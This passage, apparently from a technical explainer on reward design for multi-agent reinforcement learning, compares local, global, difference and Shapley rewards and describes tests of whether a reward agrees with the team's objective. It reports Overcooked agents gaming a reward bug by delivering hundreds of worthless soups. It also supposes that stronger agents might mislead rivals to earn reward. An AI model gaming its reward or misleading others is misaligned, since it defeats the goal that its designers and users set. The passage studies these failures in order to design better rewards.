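Leibo and colleagues also gave the agents larger neural networks, which made them more aggressive in Gathering but less likely to hunt alone in Wolfpack. They attribute this to larger networks helping agents learn whichever behaviour is harder. Aiming a beam at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting with a partner takes more than hunting alone. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards cooperated less in both games, perhaps because removing a rival brings rewards only later. But when apples grew back faster than an agent could pick them, even these agents stayed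 peaceful.

### Foraging robots

Local rewards did better than global ones in an early study of robots. In the late 1990s, Balch trained teams of one to eight simulated robots to collect red and blue objects and carry each to the bin of the same colour (*Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*). The robots had six ready-made behaviours, such as wandering or heading for the nearest red object. Starting from a random policy, each robot learned its own policy for choosing a behaviour based on nine yes-or-no facts about its situation, such as whether it was holding something.

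Balch compared three rewards. The local reward went to a robot when it delivered an object, and the global reward went to all the robots when any of them delivered one. The third, a shaped reward, was also local but added credit for steps along the way, such as picking up an object and carrying it towards its bin.

The robots learned the task under all three rewards, but teams with the global reward collected the fewest objects. Teams with the two local rewards did equally well after enough trials, and Balch found no significant difference between these teams and the best one programmed by hand. The shaped reward led to a stable policy soonest, but Balch generally preferred the plain local reward because it required fewer guesses by the programmer.

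The weakness of the global reward fits the earlier analysis of credit assignment. In a team of eight equally good robots, seven of every eight rewards a robot receives come from another robot's delivery. Each of these reinforces whatever the robot was doing at the time, such as moving in the wrong direction. Since the robots didn't share a policy, they couldn't pool their experience either. The globally rewarded robots developed the most varied policies, and in this task the more varied teams collected less.

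In the simulated robot soccer that Balch had studied in *Learning Roles*, local rewards again made the robots on a team more alike, but here the more varied teams performed better. This suggests that a global reward is better suited to soccer than to foraging. Balch thought this was because one robot can forage alone, while soccer needs a team, in which different roles are more likely to be useful.

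Balch reported no crowding, obstruction, withholding or miscoordination among the foraging robots. But the design made obstruction less likely, because every ready-made behaviour included steering around other robots, so a robot couldn't learn to block another for its own benefit. A local reward may look safer in such an experiment than it would if the robots also had to learn how to move.

### When the algorithm changes the answer

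Level-based foraging is a common test for comparing rewards because it combines cooperation and competition. According to *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents and pieces of food on a grid each have a level, and a group can collect a piece of food only if its members' levels add up to at least the level of the food. Each member i of the group then receives

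rᵢ = (food level × level of agent i) / (sum of all food levels × sum of the group's levels).

Suppose there are two pieces of food, both of level 3. Two agents of levels 1 and 2 have to work together to collect one, and they earn 1/6 and 1/3, so the individual reward encourages necessary help. But an agent of level 3 can collect the same piece alone and earn 1/2. If another agent of level 3 joins in, each earns 1/4. The individual reward therefore also encourages the second agent to join, even though it adds nothing to the team's total and could have been moving toward the other piece.

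*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Energy Coordination in Demand Response Methods*, Atrazhev's thesis built around a 2023 paper with Petr Musilek, compared individual and joint rewards in this game across several algorithms. Methods based on PPO did better with individual rewards, and so did QMIX. Methods based on A2C (advantage actor-critic), which is also a policy-gradient method but lacks PPO's limit on the size of updates, did worse with them. The task was the same throughout, so a researcher who had tried only one of these algorithms could have concluded that either type of reward was better, depending on the algorithm. A better score with individual rewards also doesn't show whether agents crowded less or learned faster.

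*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) uses much simpler learners and is even harder to interpret. Two predators and two prey move on a small grid, and each agent learns a table of values for its actions. One predator can catch a prey alone, so hunting together is optional. Predators earn 100 for a capture and lose 5 at every step, and a captured prey loses 100. In one version each agent learned from its own reward, and in the other it learned from the sum of its own reward and its teammate's. Atif and colleagues trained each version for 200,000 episodes with ten random seeds.

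On a 5 × 5 grid, with predators and prey equally fast, episodes were 3.3 steps longer when agents learned from the team's reward. On an 8 × 8 grid, episodes were 4.9 to 10.9 steps shorter in five of six combinations of speed and stamina. Shorter episodes favor the predators over the prey, but both sides switched to the team reward at the same time, so a shorter episode could mean that the predators had improved or that the prey had got worse.

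The team reward may have made learning harder for both predators and prey, hurting the predators more on the small grid and the prey more on the large one. That would fit the results on both grids. Atif and colleagues found roughly this pattern with another method, which learned from the same summed reward but also kept values for pairs of actions. Both predators and prey did worse with it than with independent learning on both grids, and on the large grid it usually hurt the prey more. But they never tested the team reward with only one side using it, so they couldn't separate its effects on the two roles.

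The results also call for caution because summing two rewards makes the reward larger, which can itself affect learning. On the large grid, the rule for choosing between actions with the same estimated value had at least as much influence as the reward. Picking the first such action on the program's list, instead of choosing at random, shortened episodes by 6.5 to 18 steps. The rule mattered so much because the agents had visited only about half of the possible states and were often choosing among actions they had never tried.

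Atif and colleagues also measured teamwork directly. Their predators often ended up at the same capture but seldom caught more together than they would have with random partners, and on the small grid they mostly approached from the same side. This may be miscoordination, but the measurements left out the agents that learned separately from the team reward, so they don't show whether changing the reward would have helped.

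### Results by type of task

| Study and task | What success depends on | Effect of a local reward | Problem observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, numbers | Information that only the others have | Much worse than a global reward | Withholding |
| Tampuu and colleagues, Pong | Both players, if the aim is a long rally | Much worse | Obstruction, through difficult shots |
| Leibo and colleagues, Gathering | Own skill, and access to scarce apples | Conflict when apples are scarce (no global reward tested) | Obstruction |
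| Leibo and colleagues, Wolfpack | One wolf, or two for a larger reward | Some lone hunting (no global reward tested) | Miscoordination or withholding, depending on the payoffs |
| Jha and colleagues, maze | Any one agent | No significant difference | Miscoordination, mainly without messages |
| Balch, foraging | Each robot's own deliveries | Better | None reported |
| Atrazhev, level-based foraging | One agent or several, depending on the food | Better or worse, depending on the algorithm | Scores alone don't identify one |
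| Atif and colleagues, predators and prey | Any one predator | Differs between grids | Possible miscoordination, not linked to the reward |

Local rewards did the most harm when the team needed an agent to do something that earned that agent nothing, such as sending its number or hitting an easy shot. In Gathering, local rewards led to conflict when an agent could get more by removing a rival. The earlier apple-harvesting study clearly shows crowding, but none of the experiments in the table does.

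Whether local rewards are safe depends on whether an agent can gain by getting in another agent's way, not on whether it can do the job alone. An agent could work alone in the maze and in Balch's robot experiments, where local rewards were safe, but an agent in Gathering can also pick apples without help, and there they were not. The maze leaves this explanation partly open, because an agent could in principle have improved its chance of winning the race by falsely reporting a dead end.

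Local rewards were most useful where agents worked mostly side by side and their results added up, as in Balch's foraging experiments. They also helped the large drone teams described earlier, though those drones' individual reward already included some credit for the team's progress. In tasks like these, there is little conflict for a global reward to prevent, and its noise makes learning harder. With small teams, this effect can be too small to notice. The smallest drone grids showed similar success under both rewards, and so did several algorithms in the 2021 comparison of independent learners.

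A null result may also depend on how capable the agents are. Leibo and colleagues found more aggression in Gathering when they gave the same kind of learner a larger network and kept the reward the same. The maze agents were small models that had learned from demonstrations to share what they found. A stronger model, trained for longer on the same individual reward, might learn to mislead its rivals to earn more reward. It might also become better at dividing up the maze, just as larger networks made the wolves better at hunting together. An experiment with the current agents is therefore weak evidence that a local reward will remain harmless if a designer replaces them with more capable ones.

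## Testing whether a reward agrees with the system objective

Training the same team under two rewards and comparing G is the most direct test of a reward, but it is slow and can leave the cause of a difference unclear. A designer can learn a lot in less time by changing one agent's action and checking how that agent's reward and G change.

### Alignment and sensitivity

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, described two properties that a per-agent reward should have. They called them factoredness and learnability, and later work often calls them alignment and sensitivity. Let aᵢ be agent i's action, a₋ᵢ the actions of all the others, and gᵢ agent i's reward. The reward is aligned if, for every a₋ᵢ and every pair of actions aᵢ and aᵢ′,

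sgn[gᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − gᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] = sgn[G(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)],

where sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A reward fails if it rises when G falls, and also if it changes when G doesn't. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, use this definition for agents that act in turn, such as language models in a pipeline. Wolpert and Tumer's original version compares whole histories of the system that start to differ when one agent changes, so it includes effects that arrive later.

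Sensitivity is a ratio:

sensitivity = E|gᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − gᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)| / E|gᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ′) − gᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)|.

The numerator of the ratio is the average change in the agent's reward when it switches to another action, and the denominator is the average change when the other agents switch. Deshmukh and colleagues use a related quantity, opacity, which is the variance of the reward when the agent's own action stays fixed and the others' actions vary. The ratio is easier to compare between rewards, because multiplying a reward by ten leaves the ratio the same but multiplies the opacity by 100.

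A global reward is always aligned, because gᵢ and G are the same function. Its weakness is low sensitivity in large systems. In the earlier example, where the global reward counts the agents that choose the right action, an agent that switches always changes the reward by 1. Suppose half of its teammates are right, and then all the teammates choose again at random. With 10 teammates, their new choices change the reward by 1.2 on average, so the sensitivity is 0.81. It falls to 0.25 with 100 teammates and 0.08 with 1,000. Wolpert and Tumer describe the agent's effect in a large system as "swamped".

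Local rewards often have the opposite problem. A reward that depends only on the agent's own action has infinite sensitivity, because the ratio's denominator is zero, but it may not be aligned. Wolpert and Tumer give an example in which two agents each choose a number and G is the product. If an agent's reward is simply its own number, raising that number from 3 to 4 always increases its reward. But if the other agent has chosen −2, the same change lowers G from −6 to −8. No reward that ignores the other agent's number can be aligned in this game, so a designer can't always have both full alignment and infinite sensitivity.

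Wolpert and Tumer prove that a reward is aligned if and only if it is an increasing function of G for each fixed combination of the other agents' actions. A designer can therefore subtract from G anything that the agent's own action doesn't affect, and the reward will stay aligned. Difference rewards are built this way to remove much of the noise from teammates.

Even with a perfectly aligned reward, an agent can lower another agent's reward as long as G rises. Wolpert and Tumer also note that equilibria under aligned rewards are only local maxima of G, as they are under a global reward.

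A similar-sounding test, which checks that the system objective G rises whenever every agent's reward rises, is too weak. Any set of local rewards that adds up to G passes it, including the rewards of drivers in a traffic jam.

### The sign test at the loading bays

In the example of ten robots and two loading bays, suppose j other robots are in bay A. A robot that moves there from bay B changes its own reward by 8.5 − j and changes G by 8.5 − 2j:

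| Others in A (j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in own reward | 8.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Change in G | 8.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 | −5.5 | −7.5 | −9.5 |
| Same sign? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | **no** | **no** | **no** | **no** | yes |

With six robots in A, for instance, a seventh that joins raises its own reward from 2.5 to 5 and lowers G from 46 to 42.5. The signs of the two changes disagree in four of the ten cases. If the other nine robots choose at random, the probability of one of those four cases is 255/512, or about half.

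The share of disagreements depends on what the other robots are doing. At the equilibrium under local rewards, nine of the ten robots are in A. Each of them has eight others there, so the signs disagree for all nine. Training on this reward therefore raises the share of disagreements from half to nine tenths. This fits Wolpert and Tumer's advice to give alignment more weight as agents approach an equilibrium.

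The local reward is much more sensitive than the global reward. At the optimum, a robot in A has four others with it. Moving to B would change its local reward by 4.5, while randomly reshuffling the others would change it by 1.23 on average, for a sensitivity of 3.7. The same two changes would alter the global reward by 0.5 and 2.75, for a sensitivity of 0.18, about a twentieth of the local reward's. A robot can therefore learn much faster from the local reward, but it learns the wrong behavior for the team whenever a move changes the two rewards in opposite directions.

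### Replaying states in a simulator

Most systems have too many states for a complete table, but a designer with a simulator can sample them:

1. Run the current policies and save some states, along with the actions the agents took.
2. Make two copies of a saved state and pick one agent. In the first copy, all agents repeat their actions. In the second, only the chosen agent does something else.
3. Run both copies with the same random numbers, so that luck doesn't affect the comparison.
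4. Record the change in the agent's reward and the change in G, then repeat with other states and agents.

The share of samples in which the signs disagree estimates how often the reward misleads an agent. With 400 independent samples, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points, whatever the size of the team. If the signs disagree in only 1% of cases, about 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement. The designer should also record the sizes of the changes, because a reward that is wrong in 1% of cases can still do great damage if those cases are crashes.

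Published formulas for this share need checking before use. *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Van Stralen and colleagues, 2022) defines alignment as the fraction of pairs of joint actions for which the reward and G change in the same direction. This formula includes pairs in which several agents act differently, but for an agent learning by itself, the pairs that matter are those that differ only in its own action. The formula also counts ties as failures, so even a global reward can score below 100%.

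*Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, 2023) implements half of this procedure. At each step, the method copies the environment once per agent, replaces that agent's action with doing nothing, and records how much the team's reward changes. It averages these changes to measure the agent's contribution. Recording the agent's own reward with and without its action would turn this into an alignment test. The number of copies grows linearly with the number of agents. Computing an exact Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every possible subteam, took about two hours for a single step with 20 agents.

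Checks like these can save a lot of training. In *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, Agogino and Tumer (2008) developed a way to visualise the properties of candidate rewards and tested it on simulated teams of rovers. In the harder of their two settings, they could find good rewards about 100 times faster this way than by running full simulations.

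### What a replay misses

A short replay misses delayed effects. A warehouse robot that skips recharging raises both its own reward and G over the next few minutes, so the signs agree, but G for the whole day may fall. The designer can run both copies for longer and add up the rewards, but then the other agents react and the comparison gets noisier. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2024) instead trains a second set of policies to choose, at each step, which agents' actions to randomise while changing the team's total reward as little as possible. The agents whose actions these policies don't randomise are the important ones. This method accounts for delayed effects, but it measures only contributions to the total, so it can't show whether an agent's own reward is aligned with G.

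The saved states can also differ from those the agents reach later in training. Random policies at the loading bays would give a disagreement rate of 50%, compared with 90% after training. In the apple-harvesting game, early states would have contained plenty of apples, because the agents were still too unskilled to strip the map. The designer therefore needs to repeat the test as training proceeds.

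Changing one agent at a time doesn't test changes that several agents have to make together. In the earlier game where two agents share a reward of K only if both choose the second action, the global reward passes the test in every state, yet the agents can stay stuck on the first action. Trying random pairs of changes would reveal this problem, but with larger groups there are soon too many combinations to try.

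Finally, an idle agent differs from an absent one. A robot standing still can block an aisle, so its measured contribution partly reflects the harm caused by the obstruction. Mahjoub and colleagues would prefer to remove agents completely, but few simulators allow it.

### Repairing rewards for two cooks

Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, used replays to help a language model repair faulty rewards. They tested the idea on three tasks for two agents:

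- In Forced Coordination, a kitchen from the cooking game Overcooked, a counter separates the two cooks, so one has to pass onions and dishes to the other.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, also from Overcooked, each cook has a complete kitchen but they share two pots. One is closer to the onions and the other to a serving counter.
- In a version of level-based foraging, the agents have to collect three pieces of food within 50 steps, and each piece needs both of them.

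In the first kitchen, only a soup with three onions earns the delivery reward of 20. Because such deliveries are rare early in training, the game also gives smaller rewards to the cook who acts: 3 for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a useful dish, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup, even a worthless one.

Urgun and Gungor's diagnostic module replays one step from a saved state twice. In one copy, a cook starts or picks up a soup while its partner stands still, and in the other, both stand still. The module then checks whether the cook's action changed its reward in the right direction. Because delivery comes much later, Urgun and Gungor specified by hand that the reward should rise for a valid soup and fall for an incomplete or worthless one. This avoids having to account for delayed effects, but it depends on the designer knowing which actions are useful. They treat a change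 in the wrong direction as a reason to inspect part of the reward, and they still test every repair by training agents on it.

The module showed that the built-in reward gave agents 5 points for picking up a worthless soup. The agents had learned to exploit this. In 150 test episodes, they delivered 407 soups, all invalid, and 386 of these contained a single onion.

For foraging, the module measures how much reward an agent receives for different kinds of movement. Its measurements showed that a hand-written reward function rewarded an agent for approaching its own nearest food, even when this took the pair further from a piece they could reach together. The repaired function slightly penalised such moves and gave almost three times as much reward as before for progress towards a common target.

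The language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, used these measurements to rewrite the reward's code. Urgun and Gungor compared the result with four alternatives, training five teams on each reward:

| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Written by hand | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.66 |
| Language model, revising in the style of Eureka | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.74 |
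| Language-model agent without the module | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.75 |
| Language-model agent with the module | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.88 |

The last two rows use the same model and other tools, so the difference between them shows what the module added. The gain was small in Asymmetric Advantages, where the agent without the module had found the recipe problem by itself. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because Urgun and Gungor ran each reward search only once. In Forced Coordination, the 95% interval for the lead over the hand-written reward is −9 to 50 points.

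The ablation gave a much clearer result. Urgun and Gungor kept the pair's total reward the same and changed only who received the smaller rewards. When the cooks shared them equally, as in the hand-written reward, the pair scored 65.6. When only the acting cook received them, the score fell to 0.4, or about one valid delivery in 50 episodes. They repeated the test on the repaired reward, which had given the cook 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5 each time the cook put an ingredient in the pot. Giving all 6 points to the cook cut the score by 67.7 points, again to 0.4, and useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode.

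This looks more like a failure to learn than a conflict of interest. Even in the failed versions, the supplier received half of the 20 points for each delivery, so supplying onions would eventually have increased its reward. The supplier probably saw too few deliveries to learn this. Urgun and Gungor gave agents twice as much training with several other rewards, but not with these two, so more experience might have helped.

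The repair also shows that correct signs aren't enough. The language model's first attempt penalised both kinds of invalid action, and the module flagged no further errors, but the trained cooks delivered nothing. The score rose to 110.7 in a development run only when the model shared the credit for placing ingredients, even though picking up a worthless soup still earned a tiny positive reward. A one-step replay can't detect the missing credit, because passing an onion changes neither the supplier's reward nor G at that step.

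These results apply only to learners that keep a separate reward for each agent. If the algorithm sums the rewards before training, it makes no difference which agent receives each reward.

### Signs to watch during training

Once training starts, a few patterns suggest that a reward is causing trouble. Each has several possible causes, which a further test can help to separate:

| Sign | Test | What the result suggests |
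|---|---|---|
| Agents' own rewards rise while G stalls | Continue training two copies of the team, one with the same reward and one with the global reward | Competition or withholding if only the globally rewarded copy improves; slow learning if both do |
| Returns become unequal | Remove the highest earner and keep the others' policies fixed | Competition if G rises; free riding if G hardly changes; if G falls sharply, the others may just be learning more slowly |
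| Messages dry up | Make silent agents send what they know, in otherwise identical runs | Withholding if G rises but the senders gain nothing; slow learning if the senders gain too |
| Agents stay idle | Freeze the teammates' policies and train only the idle agent | Slow learning if it starts to help; free riding if it stays idle although a scripted agent in its place would raise G |

The first sign can't appear in its simple form when G is the sum of the local rewards, because their average then rises and falls with G. In that case, the designer should look for a G that declines as the agents become more skilled, as it does at the loading bays. The retraining test can also mislead in a large team. If the copy with the global reward fails to improve, that reward may be too insensitive, and the local reward may still conflict with G. Repeating the replay test on the current policies is then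 a better guide.

In the loading-bay example, removing one of bay A's robots from the team at the equilibrium raises G from 29.5 to 34.5. The team loses the 3 points that robot was earning, but the reward of each of the eight robots still in the bay rises from 3 to 4. The team therefore does better with nine robots than with ten. At the optimum, removing a robot from A lowers G by 3.

Whether unequal contributions are a problem depends on the task. Mahjoub and colleagues found that, in level-based foraging, agents usually contributed more equally under the better algorithms, and that a few agents tended to dominate when each agent had its own network. But on one StarCraft map, the best known strategy sacrifices some units early, so those units contribute little for the rest of the battle. Pushing for equal contributions there would make the team worse.

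The number of messages can also be misleading. When Jha and colleagues trained teams to pool private numbers, the successful teams sent fewer messages than the unsuccessful ones, because each agent broadcast its number about once. In the unsuccessful teams, a few agents sent most of the messages. The share of agents that never send anything is a better warning sign, and it grew when Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own answer.

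## Rewarding each agent for its own contribution

A global reward is always aligned with the system objective, but in a large team it mostly reflects what the other agents did. The difference reward keeps the alignment and removes some or all of the other agents' influence. It is the value of the objective minus the value it would have had without the agent:

Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

As before, aᵢ is agent i's action and a₋ᵢ the actions of all the other agents. The symbol cᵢ stands for agent i's absence or for a fixed default action, such as standing still.

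To see that this reward is aligned, suppose the agent switches from aᵢ to aᵢ′ while the others keep their actions. The subtracted term does not depend on the agent's action, so it cancels:

Dᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = G(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

When an agent changes its action, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as G. Alignment only requires the two changes to have the same sign. Garrido-Merchán notes that G is therefore a potential function for the game, and that the equilibria are the same as under a global reward. These include the bad equilibria, so agents can still miscoordinate under a difference reward.

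In the example with ten robots and two loading bays, the k robots in bay A earn k(12 − k) together. Without one of them, the other k − 1 would earn (k − 1)(13 − k), so each robot in A has a difference reward of 13 − 2k. A robot in B adds 2.5 whatever the others do. Robots therefore gain by moving to A until it holds five, since the fifth gets 3 there but a sixth would get only 1. They settle at k = 5, where G reaches its maximum of 47.5.

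How much noise the subtraction removes depends on how the agents' effects combine. When G counts the agents that choose the right action, an agent's difference reward is 1 or 0 whatever the others do, so a single trial shows whether its action was right. The subtraction helps less with the bays, because the robots in A all slow one another down and a robot's contribution there depends on what the others do. At the optimum, a robot that moves from A to B changes its difference reward by 0.5, while randomly reshuffling the other nine changes it by 2.46 on average. The difference reward's sensitivity is therefore 0.20, only slightly higher than the global reward's 0.18.

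### Tolls

The difference reward in bay A can also be written as

13 − 2k = (12 − k) − (k − 1).

Here 12 − k is the robot's local reward, and k − 1 is the total loss it causes the other robots in the bay, each of which receives 1 less because it is there. The difference reward therefore works like a toll, subtracting this loss from the robot's local reward. At the optimum, a robot in A has a local reward of 7 and causes a loss of 4, so its difference reward is 3.

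Garrido-Merchán applies the same logic to the earlier example with two roads, where the delay on one road equals the share x of drivers on it. A toll of x on that road charges its drivers for the extra delay they cause one another. Drivers then compare 2x, the delay plus the toll, with the other road's fixed delay of 1 and split evenly, which is the optimum.

The designer of a software team can build the toll directly into each agent's reward. Wolpert and Tumer point out that this gives designers more freedom than regulators, who deal with people who already have their own goals. A ride-hailing platform is closer to a regulator, since it can only change how much its drivers earn.

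In *Reward Design for Driver Repositioning Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shou and Di (2020) give an example in which 100 idle drivers choose between two areas. One area has 50 passengers who will each pay $10, and the other has 20 who will each pay $4.90. Each driver can expect $5 in the richer area even if all 100 go there, so they all do, and the platform serves only 50 of the 70 requests, or 71.4%.

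The platform can counteract this by keeping a share of the fares in crowded areas. In Shou and Di's scheme, the share is α(1 − r), where r is the number of requests per driver in the area, and the platform takes nothing when r is 1 or more. Suppose α is 0.58 and 80 drivers go to the richer area. The platform keeps about 22% of each fare there, so a driver can expect to earn 50/80 × $7.80, or about $4.90. The other 20 drivers then do just as well in the poorer area, and the platform serves every request.

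This charge is much smaller than the harm a driver causes. When 80 drivers compete for 50 passengers, an extra driver doesn't increase the number of passengers served, so everything it earns comes at the other drivers' expense. A toll equal to that harm would take all of its income. But the toll only has to make the two areas equally attractive when drivers are split correctly between them, and a fifth of the fare is enough to do that.

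Shou and Di searched for the best charge instead of computing the harm. They trained simulated drivers under different values of α and scored each result by a weighted average of the share of requests served and the share of fares that drivers kept. They settled on α = 0.55, which raised the score from 0.83 to 0.90, compared with 0.93 at the exact optimum. The trained drivers fell slightly short because each picked an area at random with the right probabilities, so the split was rarely exactly 80 to 20. Shou and Di also applied the method to New York taxi records and arrived at a $5.10 toll for taxis entering the central business district. In simulation, the toll improved their measure of the city's goals by 7.9%.

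### The bar problem

In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (1999), Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer described an early experiment comparing the difference reward with a global reward and a local one. They called the difference reward the "wonderful life" utility, after the Frank Capra film. The experiment adapted a puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur about when to go to a bar that is dull when empty and unpleasant when crowded.

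Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights. A night with y visitors is worth αy·exp(−y/6), where α is the night's importance, and this value is highest with six visitors. Putting six agents on every night would take only 42, so some crowding is unavoidable. If α = 1 for every night, the best plan is to send six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a total value of 13.2. An even spread of 24 per night is worth only 3.1.

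The agents learned from one of three rewards:

- The global reward was the total value of all seven nights.
- The divided reward was the value of the agent's own night, divided by the number of visitors.
- The difference reward was the value of the agent's own night, minus the value that night would have had with one visitor fewer.

Each agent estimated the reward for each night and updated its estimate for the night it had attended. It usually chose nights with high estimates and experimented less over time. Wolpert and colleagues averaged the results of 50 runs for each reward, in one version where all nights counted equally and another where only one night had any value.

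| Reward | All nights count equally | Only one night counts |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | Optimal, in fewer than about 220 weeks | Optimal, in fewer than about 310 weeks |
| Global | Optimal, after 6,500 weeks | Optimal, after 1,250 weeks |
| Divided | Poor, and worse with more learning | Poor, and worse with more learning |

The global reward took more than 30 times as long as the difference reward in one version and more than 4 times as long in the other. Wolpert and colleagues attributed this to the number of agents diluting the signal. An agent's difference reward depends only on how many others chose the same night, while the global reward also varies with attendance on the other six. When only one night counted, the other six added no noise to the global reward, which may be why the gap was smaller in that version. The learning settings could also account for some of the gap, because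 all three kinds of agent used the same settings even though the global reward is many times larger than the difference reward.

The divided reward failed for the same reason as the local reward at the loading bays. When only one night has any value, agents always get some reward for attending it and none for attending any other, so they all have a reason to go then. With 168 visitors, that night is worth less than a billionth, compared with 15.5 at best. When all nights count equally, agents keep moving to the least crowded night until every night is equally crowded. Under the difference reward, the 132 agents on the crowded seventh night have no reason to move, because each has almost no effect where it is and would get a reward of about −0.03 for joining a night that already has six visitors.

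### Credit that adds up

The difference rewards at the loading bays don't add up to G. At the optimum, the five robots in A get 3 each and the five in B get 2.5 each, for a total of 27.5, while G is 47.5. The remaining 20 is the sum of the tolls on the five robots in A.

The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result in game theory, always adds up. Imagine the agents joining the team one at a time in random order. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. If v(C) is the result that a group C achieves, this is

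φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ],

where the sum covers every group C that doesn't include agent i. The difference reward is the special case in which the agent always joins last. It needs one comparison per agent, while an exact Shapley value needs 2ⁿ⁻¹, so developers usually estimate it from a sample of orders.

For the bays, keep each robot's choice fixed and let the robots join in random order. The mth robot to join A adds 13 − 2m. Any given robot in A is equally likely to be the 1st, 2nd or kth to arrive, so on average it adds

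13 − (k + 1) = 12 − k.

This equals the local reward, so robots with Shapley credit crowd into bay A until k = 9, just as they do when each keeps what it earns.

| Reward | Robot in A | Robot in B | Adds up to G? | Aligned? | Robots in A at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 12 − k | 2.5 | Yes | No | 9 |
| Shapley | 12 − k | 2.5 | Yes | No | 9 |
| Equal share of G | G/10 | G/10 | Yes | Yes | 5 |
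| Difference | 13 − 2k | 2.5 | No | Yes | 5 |

Adding up to G and being aligned are therefore separate properties. An equal share has both here, but it is just the global reward divided by ten, with the same noise. Difference rewards add up to less than G when agents get in one another's way and to more than G when agents need one another. For example, if a task is worth 10 and requires both of two agents, each agent has a difference reward of 10 but a Shapley value of 5.

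Research on utility design, in which a designer chooses rewards for self-interested agents that share resources, makes a similar distinction. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014), which builds on work by Jason Marden and Adam Wierman, studies rules for dividing a resource's value among the agents that use it. Any rule that always distributes the full value and guarantees an equilibrium in which no agent randomises must be a kind of weighted Shapley value. Rules based on marginal contributions, like the difference reward, also guarantee such an equilibrium but need not distribute the full value. Neither guarantee rules out a bad equilibrium, such as nine robots ending up in A.

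*Compensation Design* (2026) describes a setting where even the guarantee for Shapley sharing fails. If agents have private costs of taking part and payments must stay within a budget, there may be no equilibrium without randomising.

The difference between the two properties matters for language models because some researchers recommend Shapley credit to prevent competition. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, argue that an agent can't gain by sabotage, because sabotage shrinks the total to be divided, and that copying another agent's work earns almost nothing. They ran no experiments, and neither claim holds in general. When a sixth robot moves to bay A, its Shapley credit rises even though G falls. If two agents both submit a fix worth 1 and either fix would have been enough, each gets a credit of 0.5. Shapley credit makes more sense for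 sharing income among agents with different owners, where the payments have to add up to the total.

### What a difference reward needs

To compute a difference reward, the designer has to know what G would have been without the agent. In the bar problem this takes only a formula and a count of the visitors. Most systems need a simulator, or have to run part of the task again for every agent. This extra work can outweigh the benefit. Deshmukh and colleagues tested C3, a method that measures an agent's effect by replaying the rest of the task, on teams of ten simulated agents that act one after another. They gave each method the same number of reward evaluations, and C3 used so many of them on replays that it did worse than giving every agent the team's reward. Over the course of training, C3 fell short of the best possible reward by 0.273 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.125 for the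 team reward.

Robots in the field can sometimes estimate their effect on others, even though they can't replay events. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, 2026) simulates up to 36 small robots that gather pucks and learn how to react when they are about to collide. The robots don't communicate. Each one measures how long it spends avoiding a collision and how long it then works undisturbed. A self-interested reward is the working time minus the avoidance time. The difference reward also subtracts an estimate of the time the other robots lose.

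One learner, which stored values for all 256 combinations of its eight sensor readings, did much worse with the self-interested reward. Another, which treated each sensor separately, did about equally well with both rewards. Shtossel and Kaminka have no explanation for this. The simpler learner may have been unable to represent the more selfish behaviour, but they did not test that.

The designer also has to choose the default action. At the loading bays, the comparison could be with an absent robot, with the same robot in B, or with the same robot in A:

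| Comparison | Reward in A | Reward in B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot absent | 13 − 2k | 2.5 |
| Robot in B | 10.5 − 2k | 0 |
| Robot in A | 0 | 2k − 8.5 |

All three rewards are aligned and lead to k = 5, because the proof works for any fixed default. But the default determines which robots have a noisy reward. If the comparison is with a robot in A, the robots in B have noisy rewards, even though the other robots' actions don't affect what robots in B earn.

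A designer could also let the other robots rearrange themselves after one has left. With nine robots, the best possible total is 45, so every robot's reward would be G − 45. This reward is still aligned, but subtracting the same number every time removes no noise. According to Garrido-Merchán, an auction rule called the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism uses this kind of comparison to charge each bidder for the harm its presence does to the others. The aim there is to make honest bidding worthwhile, and noise is not a concern.

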